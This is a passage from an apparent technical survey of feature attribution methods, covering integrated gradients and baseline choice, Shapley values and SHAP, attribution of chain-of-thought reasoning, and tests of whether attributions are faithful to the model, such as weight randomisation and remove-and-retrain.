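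Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove that integrated gradients is the only attribution method that satisfies certain sets of stronger axioms. One set includes proportionality, which requires credit to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), integrated gradients satisfies this by dividing the output of 64 into 16 and 48, whereas the average over orders gives 19 and 45. Another result concerns products of powers of the features, which integrated gradients divides in proportion to the exponents when the baseline is zero. For example, x₁²x₂ equals 12 at (2, 3), of which x₁ gets 8 and x₂ gets 4. Integrated gradients is the only method that follows this rule and whose attributions for a function's Taylor approximations converge to its attribution for the function. The proof doesn't show that squaring a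 feature should double its credit, which depends on what credit should mean.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, object from the other side that the axioms are too restrictive. They show that completeness, linearity and the second part of sensitivity force any attribution of a smooth model into the form

gradient × (input − baseline) + the attribution of a remainder.

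The remainder is what a linear approximation of the model leaves out. If the method's attributions also change only gradually as the model changes, the remainder's attribution has a bound proportional to the model's largest curvature. All such methods therefore give almost the same attributions for a nearly linear model. But the bound also grows with the number of features, so it barely constrains the attributions for a strongly curved network with thousands of inputs. The two criticisms are compatible because the axioms fix the credit for the linear part of a model but leave open the credit for joint effects, which is where (3, 3), (0, 6) and (6, 0) differ.

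Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity and build attributions from very simple functions. With two features between 0 and 1, one version of their method sets each feature's attribution to the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies. For x₁·x₂ at (0.5, 0.5), each feature gets 0.25, so the attributions total 0.5 while the output is 0.25. Their approach avoids the restrictions, but its attributions are no longer shares of the output.

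### Choosing the baseline

Even with the path settled, the credits depend on where it starts. These are the straight-line credits for x₁·x₂ at (2, 3) from four baselines:

| Baseline | Rise in output | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The first row shows the combined effect of raising both features from zero. The third row shows the effect of raising x₂ when x₁ was already 2. A feature that has the same value in the baseline and the input always gets an attribution of zero, however much the model depends on it.

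Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the credits divide up the output itself. They add that the baseline should also carry no signal. An engineer could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that the network gives it a score of zero for "elephant". If that photograph were the baseline, the credits for a real elephant would contain traces of the microscope. A black image and an image of random noise both meet the two conditions, but they give different maps.

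Black pixels get no credit against a black baseline, and Lundstrom and colleagues list several remedies that other researchers have proposed. A tutorial for the software library TensorFlow averages the results from a black and a white baseline. Erion and colleagues average over training images as baselines, arguing that solid black and solid white pictures are unlike anything the network saw in training. Comparing a picture with typical pictures is reasonable, but it measures something different from comparing it with a black one.

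Imperfect baselines have still produced useful findings. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein, using a baseline with every feature set to zero. Several atoms in one molecule received identical credit although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers found that the architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so the network could not distinguish such atoms. They also found that, in a network that classifies questions by the type of answer needed, the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no question.

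### The empty sentence in language models

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used an embedding of all zeros as the baseline for each token. They acknowledged that this is not a valid input, but argued that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings. Liu and colleagues tested this baseline on current language models and found that it can produce badly wrong attributions. In the example where the gradient had traced "liberal" to "Columbia", integrated gradients gave most of the credit to the first tokens of the sentence.

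To find the cause, they plotted the gradients at several points along the line. At α ≈ 0.01, every embedding is almost zero, so the input is very unlike the text the model was trained on. The gradient there was concentrated on the earliest positions and fell roughly exponentially after them, which Liu and colleagues attributed to attention sinks. Gradients in this region were also large, so they dominated the average. Further along the line, function words such as "and" often had the highest values. Completeness does not prevent this, because any change in the output along the path from the empty sentence to the real one must be attributed to some token.

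Their deletion tests show the extent of the problem. They repeated the previous section's test with padding tokens, which normally fill unused space, instead of zeros. More negative numbers are again better.

| Model and dataset | Integrated gradients, zeros | Gradient times input, zeros | Integrated gradients, padding | Gradient times input, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | −0.69 | −1.12 | −0.77 | −1.32 |
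| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | −0.69 | −1.56 | −0.81 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.80 | −1.81 |
| Gemma-3 4B, IWSLT2017 | −1.34 | −1.17 | −0.42 | −0.43 |

On LLaMA-3.2 3B, integrated gradients did much worse than the less compute-intensive method under both kinds of deletion, despite using about 20 times the computation. On Qwen2.5 3B, the two methods did equally well. On the Gemma models, the results depended on what replaced the deleted tokens. Integrated gradients had a large deficit in one case and its only clear win in another, but both differences disappeared when the replacements were padding tokens. These results support the claim that the zero baseline does serious damage in some models, which is narrower than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that integrated gradients performs poorly for large language models. The tests also measure only how well a method ranks tokens.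 Liu and colleagues scored each token by the length of its list of credits, which discards the credits' signs, so the scores no longer satisfy completeness.

### Training a model to recognise absence

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a baseline can represent absence only if the model has learned during training what absence looks like. Their model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model, which starts with mask tokens in place of the words to be generated and fills them in over many steps. Training hides a random share of the tokens in each block of text, from almost none to almost all, and the model learns to restore them. The mask token's embedding thus comes to represent a position about which the model has no information, and Madsen and colleagues use it as the baseline. Models that generate text from left to right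 are not trained in this way to treat zeros or padding as missing information.

Using the mask token as the baseline fixes the start of the path more convincingly than the middle. In training, each position held either a mask token or a word, never an embedding partway between them, so the model could still behave erratically at those intermediate points. Madsen and colleagues nonetheless describe the line from mask to word as a path of states that the model was trained on.

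Their formula is also written for one token's embedding at a time. If only that embedding changes while the rest of the prompt stays fixed, then by the fundamental theorem of calculus, the token's score exactly equals the change in the output from masking that token alone. The scores of different tokens then need not sum to the effect of masking the whole prompt, as they would if all the embeddings changed together.

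A diffusion model raises a further question, because its answer takes shape over many steps and an attribution of the final text says nothing about when each part of the prompt mattered. Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, apply integrated gradients separately at each step t and each layer ℓ of the network. They call the method Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients:

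DLIG = (a − a′) × ∫₀¹ ∂Fₜ/∂a (a′ + α(a − a′)) dα.

Here a is the list of activations at layer ℓ with the prompt visible, and a′ is the list with the prompt hidden by mask tokens and the text generated so far unchanged. In the basic version, the score Fₜ is the total log-probability of the words the model has committed to by step t. The axioms carry over because this is ordinary integrated gradients applied to the part of the network above layer ℓ. The credits at each layer and step therefore sum to the difference the prompt makes to Fₜ. In a check of 72 combinations of layer and step, with 1,000 points on each path, the largest relative error was 0.8 percent.

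However, the sum covers all positions, including those of the generated words. Above the first layers, those positions already contain information from the prompt, so they receive some of the credit that belongs to the prompt. Activations at a word's position also reflect neighbouring words, so the credit at a position is only a rough measure of the credit for the word there.

Aswal and Hudelot used integrated gradients to test guesses about DiffuGPT-M, a model with 355 million parameters. One task was to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The model answers yes too often, so it was right on 91 percent of the pairs where the meaning is the same and 36 percent of the pairs where it differs. One possible explanation was that yes and no answers depend on different depths of the network. The attributions for both answers centred just above layer 7 of 24, which counts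 against that explanation.

On puzzles that require a chain of facts, they compared 286 successes with 69 failures. Support for the correct option was concentrated on the right chain to nearly the same degree in both groups, so the failures did not come from the model attending to the wrong facts. They present such results as a first check that takes little compute, to be done before experiments that intervene on the network, since a gradient shows what the score is sensitive to but does not identify the mechanism that produced it.

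### Paths made of distributions

The empty-sentence problem is one case of a general weakness, which is that the credits depend on the model's behaviour along the whole line, even far from the input. Murphy and Shrestha (2026) demonstrate this with functions of two features in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*. They placed a small bump in the output at some distance from the input and moved it around a circle centred on the baseline. The function near the input hardly changed, but the credits shifted sharply when the bump crossed the line. They call such effects shadows.

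Their method, Reveal-IG, replaces the points on the line with probability distributions. At each stage it draws random inputs z from a distribution with adjustable settings θ and uses the model's average output,

G(θ) = E[F(z)].

The first distribution is broad and represents knowing almost nothing about the input. Later ones narrow until nearly all the draws are close to the input. For images, each colour value of each pixel starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, in normalised input units, and ends with its true value as the mean and a standard deviation of 0.25. A feature's credit is the change in G caused by moving its mean plus the change caused by narrowing its spread. A bump on the line now affects only some of the draws, so its effect is weaker but does not vanish.

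Murphy and Shrestha compared the methods on 1,000 photographs and the image network ResNet-50. Integrated gradients accumulated most of its credit early, near the baseline, and Reveal-IG accumulated most of it late, near the actual picture. One test measured how well the credits of a random set of pixels predict the change in the network's score when the researchers remove that set. Reveal-IG scored 0.080, against 0.020 for integrated gradients and 0.036 for the next best method. This is a clear improvement, but the relationship is still very weak, since a perfect result would be 1. When the researchers ignored the signs of the credits, an older method that gradually sharpens a blurred picture did slightly better than Reveal-IG.

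The method also suits tables, where a straight line can pass through records that make no sense, such as one halfway between two categories. For tables, Reveal-IG draws each column's values from real records and gradually favours those close to the applicant's or customer's own. It needs no gradients of the model, so it also works for decision trees. But drawing each column separately can still combine values that never occur together, and the image version ignores the relations between neighbouring pixels. An attribution took 1.1 seconds instead of 0.165 for an image, and about 1.5 seconds instead of a few milliseconds for a small table.

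Completeness still holds in a modified form, with the credits summing to the change in average output between the first distribution and the last. Because the last distribution still has some spread, its average output is close to F(x) but not equal to it. The division of joint effects is as much a matter of choice as before. For x₁·x₂ with independent draws, the average output is the product of the two means, regardless of the spread of the draws. If the means move in a straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 3), the credits are again (3, 3), but if the first mean moves before the second, they are (0, 6).

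## Removing features and Shapley values

A more direct way to measure a feature's contribution is to remove the feature and run the model again. This requires no gradients, so it works on any model you can run, including decision trees. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, count 26 explanation methods based on simulated removal. The methods differ in which features they remove together, what values they substitute, and how they turn the results into one number per feature.

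### Occlusion and LIME

Occlusion removes one part of the input at a time. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes sliding a grey square over a photograph and recording the classifier's output at each position, to check whether the network was recognising the object or its surroundings. Occlusion misses duplicated evidence, as does the one-at-a-time removal in Shrikumar and colleagues' saturation example.

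*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which removes parts of an input in many combinations. For a photograph, LIME divides the picture into patches, replaces some of them with the average of neighbouring pixels, and records the output for each altered picture. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which patches are present, giving more weight to pictures closer to the original. Each patch's credit is its coefficient in this model. Lundberg and Lee (2017) point out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that because LIME sets the weights by rule of thumb, the credits need not sum to the change in output.

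### Averaging over orders

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of joint work. A game consists of n players and a rule v that assigns a value v(S) to every subset S of the players, called a coalition. In attribution, the players are features, and the value function v gives the model's output when only the features in S are present.

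Take an example from Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*. The model is f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃, the input is (1, 1, 1), and the features are independent with an average of 0. If an absent feature counts as unknown, the game is:

| Features present | Average output v |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 1 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 2 |
| All three | 3 |

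Now let the features join one at a time, and credit each with the change in v when it joins. x₁ adds 1 whenever it joins. x₂ adds 0 if it joins before x₃ and 2 if it joins after. The Shapley value averages these contributions over all six orders, so x₂ gets 1, as does x₃, and the credits are (1, 1, 1). In general,

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in it. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

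Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms for every game: completeness, linearity and symmetry, applied to games instead of models, and the rule that a player who never changes the value of a coalition gets no credit. Sarpong and Commey set out the proof, which uses simple games where a coalition has value 1 if it includes every member of some team and 0 otherwise. In such a game, outsiders get nothing and the team members share the 1 equally. Every game is a weighted sum of these simple ones, so linearity determines the credit in every other game. The game in the table is 1 times the game of the team {x₁} plus 2 times the game of the team {x₂, x₃}, which again gives (1, 1, 1).

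Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from other properties, chiefly completeness and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every coalition as before, its credit must not fall. They claimed that these properties imply equal treatment of interchangeable features. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) disproves this with a counterexample. Adding features in one fixed order every time satisfies completeness and consistency, but in the example above it gives the whole joint effect of 2 to whichever of x₂ and x₃ comes later. Sharing a joint effect equally is therefore a separate assumption that anyone who uses Shapley values has to accept.

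### How SHAP approximates the average

An exact calculation needs v for all 2ⁿ coalitions, about a million for 20 features and a billion for 30, and each value of v may itself be an average over many runs of the model. Software therefore approximates Shapley values, most simply by sampling random orders of the features and averaging each feature's contributions.

SHAP, the framework of Lundberg and Lee, includes a more efficient procedure called Kernel SHAP. Like LIME, it fits a linear model to the outputs for a sample of coalitions, but it replaces LIME's weights with

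weight of S = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The fit must also match v exactly for the empty coalition and the full one. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with these weights and all coalitions included, the coefficients are the Shapley values. With 15 features, a coalition of one feature or of 14 counts 1,716 times as much as a coalition of seven.

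In the three-feature example, the coefficients are again (1, 1, 1). This linear model predicts 1 when only x₂ is present, but the true value is 0. It is wrong by 1 for four of the six coalitions other than the empty and full ones, even though no additive model fits better under these weights.

Other versions use the structure of particular models. Deep SHAP passes credits back through a network with DeepLIFT's multipliers, which is fast but approximate. TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for decision trees in time that grows with the number and size of the trees instead of with 2ⁿ.

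### What an absent feature means

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the value function has to say what replaces it. There are two common rules. Replacement, also called the interventional rule, keeps the present features and fills in the others with values drawn from the data, regardless of what the present features are:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

Conditioning uses only those values of the absent features that occur together with the present ones:

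v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The two rules agree if the features are independent. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much they can differ when the features are dependent. Let X₁ and X₂ be fair bits that are always equal, let the model be f = x₁, and let the input be (1, 1). The average output is ½.

| Rule | v(none) | v(x₁ present) | v(x₂ present) | v(both) | Credits |
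|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | (½, 0) |
| Conditioning | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | (¼, ¼) |

Under replacement, fixing x₂ at 1 leaves x₁ random, so the average output stays at ½ and x₂ gets an attribution of 0. Under conditioning, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so the expected output rises to 1. The first bit added gets ½ and the second gets 0, so averaging over the two orders gives each bit ¼.

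x₂ receives a credit of ¼ even though the model never uses it. This does not break the axiom that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that the axiom applies to the game, not the model, and conditioning creates a game in which x₂ matters.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditioning. Conditional averages are hard to compute, so they approximated these averages by treating the features as independent, which amounts to replacement. Much of the later dispute is over whether better software should follow their definition more closely or abandon it.

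### Replacement or conditioning

Janzing and colleagues would abandon conditioning. They distinguish an applicant's real characteristics from the numbers the software reads. Income and home address may have common causes in the world, but the software's output depends only on the numbers, and an engineer could overwrite one without changing the others. Replacement gives the average result of doing so, and computing it requires no knowledge of causal relationships outside the computer. Conditioning, however, mixes a feature's own effect with the effects of everything correlated with it.

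The main objection to replacement is that it runs the model on inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0) in the example with equal bits. Suppose the model were f = 11x₁ − 10x₂. Because the bits are always equal, this model gives the same output as f = x₁ for every real input, but replacement gives x₁ a credit of 5.5 and x₂ a credit of −5 for an output only ½ above average. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland raised this kind of objection for uses in risk management, where highly correlated features can get implausibly large credits.

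A defender of replacement can answer that the formula does contain two large opposing weights, and that anyone who changed one input alone would see their effect. This is a good answer if the question is how the model computes its output, because conditioning gives (¼, ¼) for both formulas, and for f = x₂ as well, so it does not distinguish them. The answer is weaker for a neural network, whose behaviour on impossible inputs may be an accident of training that never affects anyone.

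Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and give an experiment for each side. To support replacement, they trained a logistic regression to predict default from the records of the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and changed as many as ten of them, one after another, to their average values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when they used replacement to rank the features.

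This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's credit under replacement equals the drop in the score from setting that feature to its average. The experiment confirms that replacement describes the model, but it does not show that applicants could change one feature while the others stayed the same.

Chen and colleagues illustrated conditioning with measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional credit recovered more of the 40 than ranking by replacement, because a gene that the model ignored could still get credit through its correlation with one that the model used. This is useful to a biologist looking for candidates to test. However, when they switched from the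 Lasso to an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, credits under replacement spread out as well. Part of conditioning's advantage therefore came from compensating for an unsuitable model.

Conditional credits also depend on which features the analyst lists. Chen and colleagues used health survey data on 25,535 people to build a linear model that predicted the risk of death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the features to be explained, it received credit although the model did not use it, and the other features' credits shrank. This effect could help an auditor find out whether a lender's model relies on a stand-in for a characteristic the lender deliberately left out, though a simple check of correlations could do the same.

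A compromise is to use causal knowledge about the features themselves. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) defines credit by a feature's total effect on the prediction, including its effect through other features. If X₁ causes X₂ in the example with equal bits, setting x₂ has no effect on x₁ and the credits are (½, 0). If X₂ causes X₁, setting x₂ also sets x₁, and the credits are (¼, ¼). This approach requires knowing the causal structure. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argue more generally that fixing the mathematical problems of Shapley values brings new complications. The matter is still open, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) again calls it a source of controversy.

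Replacement is better than conditioning for finding out which inputs a model uses, provided that the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs is also of interest. With conditioning, the value function is the best estimate of the output, in terms of average squared error, that a person who knows the data and the model could make after seeing only some of the features. This is closer to how people measure uncertainty about a model's behaviour, but it is less informative about how the model works.

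### What the additive summary discards

Under either rule, one number per feature has to stand for a contribution that may vary from coalition to coalition. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues measure what gets lost with Shapley residuals. They place the coalitions at the corners of a cube with one dimension per feature, so that each edge joins two coalitions that differ by one feature. Let ∇v be the list of changes in v along all the edges. Let ∇ᵢv be the same list with zeros everywhere except on the edges where feature i joins. They then look for the game vᵢ whose own changes, ∇vᵢ, come closest to ∇ᵢv in squared error. Its value for the full set of features is the Shapley value of i, and the residual is the part that does not fit:

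rᵢ = ∇ᵢv − ∇vᵢ.

The residual is zero exactly when feature i contributes the same amount to every coalition. In a game with two features, its length is half the difference between the feature's contribution when it joins first and when it joins second. Four cases show what this adds to the credit:

| Feature | Contribution if first | Contribution if second | Shapley value | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
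| Gender, in an admissions rule | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Light, in an occupancy model | 0.16 | −0.24 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| x₁ of the equal bits, replacement | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| x₁ of the equal bits, conditioning | ½ | 0 | ¼ | ¼ |

The invented admissions rule gives each applicant a score f = g + d − 2gd, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 depending on the department. The university admits anyone with a score above 0. A woman who applies to department 1 scores 0 and is rejected, while a man scores 2 and is admitted. Yet her Shapley value for gender is 0, because gender's two contributions cancel. An auditor who saw only the Shapley values would conclude that gender played no part in the decision.

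The same cancellation occurs in the occupancy model, a small decision tree trained on real data that uses the light level and the hour to predict whether an office is occupied. A light level of 320 raises the estimate from 0.24 to 0.40 if the hour is unknown, but lowers it from 0.25 to 0.01 if the hour is known to be 10. Light gets a credit close to zero even though the prediction depends heavily on it.

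Residuals can also show which features interact. The models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃ both have credits of (1, 1, 1) at the input (1, 1, 1), but raising x₂ slightly changes the second model's output twice as much. The first model's residuals are all zero. In the second model, x₂ and x₃ each have a nonzero residual, but the residual of the pair taken together is zero, so the two interact only with each other.

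Correlations in the data also produce residuals under conditioning, as the last row of the table shows, so a residual can come from features that carry the same information or from features that work jointly. Computing residuals requires the full game, which is practical only for up to about 20 to 30 features, and Kumar and colleagues did not test whether residuals help people make better decisions. A large residual is a warning that the credits for one output are misleading, but it doesn't mean that the model is hard to understand, since the admissions rule has a large residual and fits on one line.

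### Attributing a long text

The models discussed so far each return one number. A language model that solves a mathematics problem may write dozens of sentences of reasoning before its answer, and each sentence becomes part of the input for the next. The features are then no longer a fixed list, because the answer depends mostly on text that the model itself produced.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divide both the question and the response into units, such as sentences. Their method, AttriCoT, removes one unit at a time, runs the model on the remaining text, and records the average log-probability per token of each later unit. It then fits a linear model for each unit t:

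log-probability of t = constant + Σ_s (score of s for t) × (1 if s is present, 0 if not).

This combines occlusion with the linear fit of LIME. When removing units one at a time, with no penalty on large scores, each score is the drop in log-probability from removing unit s. A question and response totaling 50 units take about 50 runs, compared with 2⁵⁰ coalitions for an exact Shapley value. The result is a table of every unit's influence on every later one.

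To test the scores, Wei and colleagues removed up to 20 percent of the units before a given unit, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how far the given unit's log-probability fell. The table gives the area under the resulting curve for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A higher number means the method found units that mattered more. Thought Anchors, an earlier method, hides one sentence at a time and measures how much the whole distribution over next tokens changes.

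| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 166.6 |
| AttriCoT, also removing pairs | 232.4 | 218.6 | 168.0 |
| Thought Anchors | 195.6 | 181.8 | 161.3 |
| The model ranks the units itself | 107.3 | 117.8 | 67.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B ranks the units | 135.8 | 142.6 | 72.1 |

AttriCoT beat Thought Anchors in 19 of 20 combinations of four models and five datasets, though mostly by small margins on ZebraLogic's logic puzzles. The test favours AttriCoT somewhat, because it measures the same drop in log-probability that AttriCoT uses to compute its scores. The gap between AttriCoT and the last two rows is too large for this to fully explain. These models were poor at identifying which earlier steps their own text depended on, and a much larger model did only somewhat better.

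Removing pairs as well as single units doubled the number of runs and barely improved the results. Single removals can still miss a fact that the reasoning states twice, for the same reason that occlusion misses duplicated evidence. A random sample of pairs will rarely include the two sentences that state the fact.

The scores also showed that the question's influence, relative to that of the models' own earlier text, started high, declined, and generally rose again between about 50 and 80 percent of the way through. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models were checking a solution against the question, but have not yet confirmed this.

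A user may care less about individual steps than about which parts of the prompt led to the answer. The usual approach scores the prompt directly against the answer and ignores the text in between. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose passing the influence through that text instead. Their framework, CAGE, takes scores from any attribution method, sets negative ones to zero, and rescales the scores for each generated sentence to sum to 1. The influence of a prompt sentence p on a generated sentence t is then

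total(p, t) = direct(p, t) + Σᵢ direct(i, t) × total(p, i),

where i runs over the generated sentences before t. Suppose the answer depends 20 percent on prompt sentence B and 80 percent on a line of working, which depends entirely on prompt sentence A. The direct approach sees only B. CAGE gives 80 percent of the credit to A and 20 percent to B.

Walker and Ewetz tested this on arithmetic word problems to which they had added irrelevant sentences. They counted a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the credit was within 50 percent of an equal share. Across five attribution methods and four models, CAGE covered more sentences in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40 percent. With simple sentence removal on Qwen 3 4B, CAGE raised coverage from 0.19 to 0.44. The best combination reached only 0.64. This measure assumes that every relevant sentence deserves equal credit,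 an assumption that matters less in deletion tests. Walker and Ewetz report 80 deletion tests on the word problems and two other datasets. CAGE did better in all of them, by averages of 16 percent on the word problems and 11 percent on the others.

These gains come with a loss of information about the size and direction of effects. A sentence that made the answer less likely gets a score of zero, and the prompt's shares sum to 1 however much or little it changed the answer's probability. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative scores or dropping the rescaling made the results substantially worse, because positive and negative influences cancel or grow as they pass through many steps.

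Both methods also remove parts of the prompt or the response without regenerating the rest of the response. If a user had left a sentence out of the prompt, the model might have reasoned completely differently. Finding out requires generating new responses, which Wei and colleagues avoided because it takes far more computation.

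## Tests of whether attributions reflect the model

An attribution can satisfy every axiom and still mislead its reader, as the Shapley value of 0 for gender did in the admissions rule. Researchers call an attribution faithful if it agrees with what the model does. Faithfulness is different from simulatability, which is how well a person who has seen the explanation can predict the model's outputs. Nobody knows the correct attribution for a large network, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, by scrambling the network, deleting features from the input, or planting a known cause.

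### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness with two conditions. Both refer to a set of interventions, which are changes to the input, such as hiding a word, or to the model's internals.

- Agreement: the attribution predicts the effect of each intervention to within a chosen tolerance ξ. If Δ is the measured change in the output and Δ̂ is the change that the credits imply, then |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ.
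- Validity: the model's training covered the altered inputs or internal states that the interventions produce.

The gradient fails the first condition in the saturated network because it is 0 at x = 2, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output by 1. Replacing words with zeros fails the second condition in most language models because their training never included such inputs.

Faithfulness depends on which interventions the test includes. In Shrikumar and colleagues' saturation example, f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at the input (1, 1), removing one feature changes nothing and removing both lowers the output by 1. Credits of (0, 0) predict both single removals exactly but miss the joint removal by 1. The Shapley values, (½, ½), predict the joint removal exactly but overstate the effect of each single removal by ½. No method that assigns one number per feature can eliminate the error, because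 any pair of credits misses at least one of the three effects by at least ⅓.

Requiring validity rules out removal tests on most existing models. As in the dispute over replacement and conditioning, the choice to require it depends on whether the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs is of interest.

### Randomising the weights

If an attribution describes what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. At each stage they compared the new attribution map with the original. In a second test they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised over 95 percent of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained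 network.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, hardly changed when the weights were randomized. Its maps looked much like the output of a classical edge detector, which uses no trained model.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the credits. When they ignored the signs, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird in one picture was still visible after several stages. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input, so the shape of a handwritten digit on a black background stays visible whatever the weights are. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Investigating sanity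 checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and also found a rank correlation near zero for integrated gradients once the last layer was random.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) points out that a method that returned pure noise would score extremely well on these tests, since its maps before and after the model's weights were randomized would be unrelated. Raw gradients resemble noise, so their good scores may partly reflect noisiness instead of sensitivity to the model.

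They also argue that a faithful map should change only partly when randomisation starts from the top, because the lower layers are intact at first. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so the lake should get a low attribution both before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, an image network with connections that skip some layers, the scores for 1,000 classes remained significantly correlated with the originals after one layer was randomised, so an attribution that hardly changed would be correct.

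A second kind of test ranked the methods in nearly the opposite order. When Binder and colleagues blurred patches of the image, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted the change in output much better than the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. Results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed the sanity check.

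*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposes two repairs to the randomisation test, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) presents them again. One averages over several samples to reduce the effect of noise. The other measures how much more complex the map becomes once all the weights are random, instead of comparing maps. A map of pure noise should fail this version because randomising the weights barely changes its complexity. The randomisation test can catch maps that barely depend on the network, but even with these repairs it doesn't check whether the attributions predict the effect of any change to the input.

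### Deleting features, with and without retraining

Deletion tests come closer to checking whether attributions agree with the model. The tester removes the features given the most credit and measures how far the output falls, or removes those given the least and checks that it hardly moves. The validity of these tests is uncertain because a large fall may mean that the features mattered or that the network had never seen an input with features missing in that way. What replaces the removed features can therefore decide the result, as it did in Liu and colleagues' comparison of methods on the Gemma models.

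Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019, remove-and-retrain (ROAR). As *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) describes it, the tester computes an attribution map for every training and test image, deletes the top-ranked pixels from each image, trains a new network on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map is judged to be. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, its unfamiliarity with such images no longer explains a drop in accuracy.

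However, because ROAR retrains the model, it measures how much information about the label is left in the data, and the original model may have used different information. In the earlier example of two identical columns for missed payments, a correct attribution gives all the credit to the column that the model uses. After that column is deleted, the retrained model uses the other one, so accuracy stays the same and ROAR rates the correct attribution as worthless.

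Song and colleagues show that this also favours bad maps. They deleted pixels from CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, without using any model. In one version they deleted scattered random pixels, and in the other they deleted a single random rectangle of the same area. The table gives the accuracy after retraining.

| Share of pixels deleted | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
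| Random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

The rectangle scores far better on ROAR, although neither version contains any information about a network. A network can often guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a missing head. Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from several attribution methods. Blurring a map cannot add information about the network that produced it, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A different filter that also makes maps blockier improved it in 74. Many of the improvements were small.

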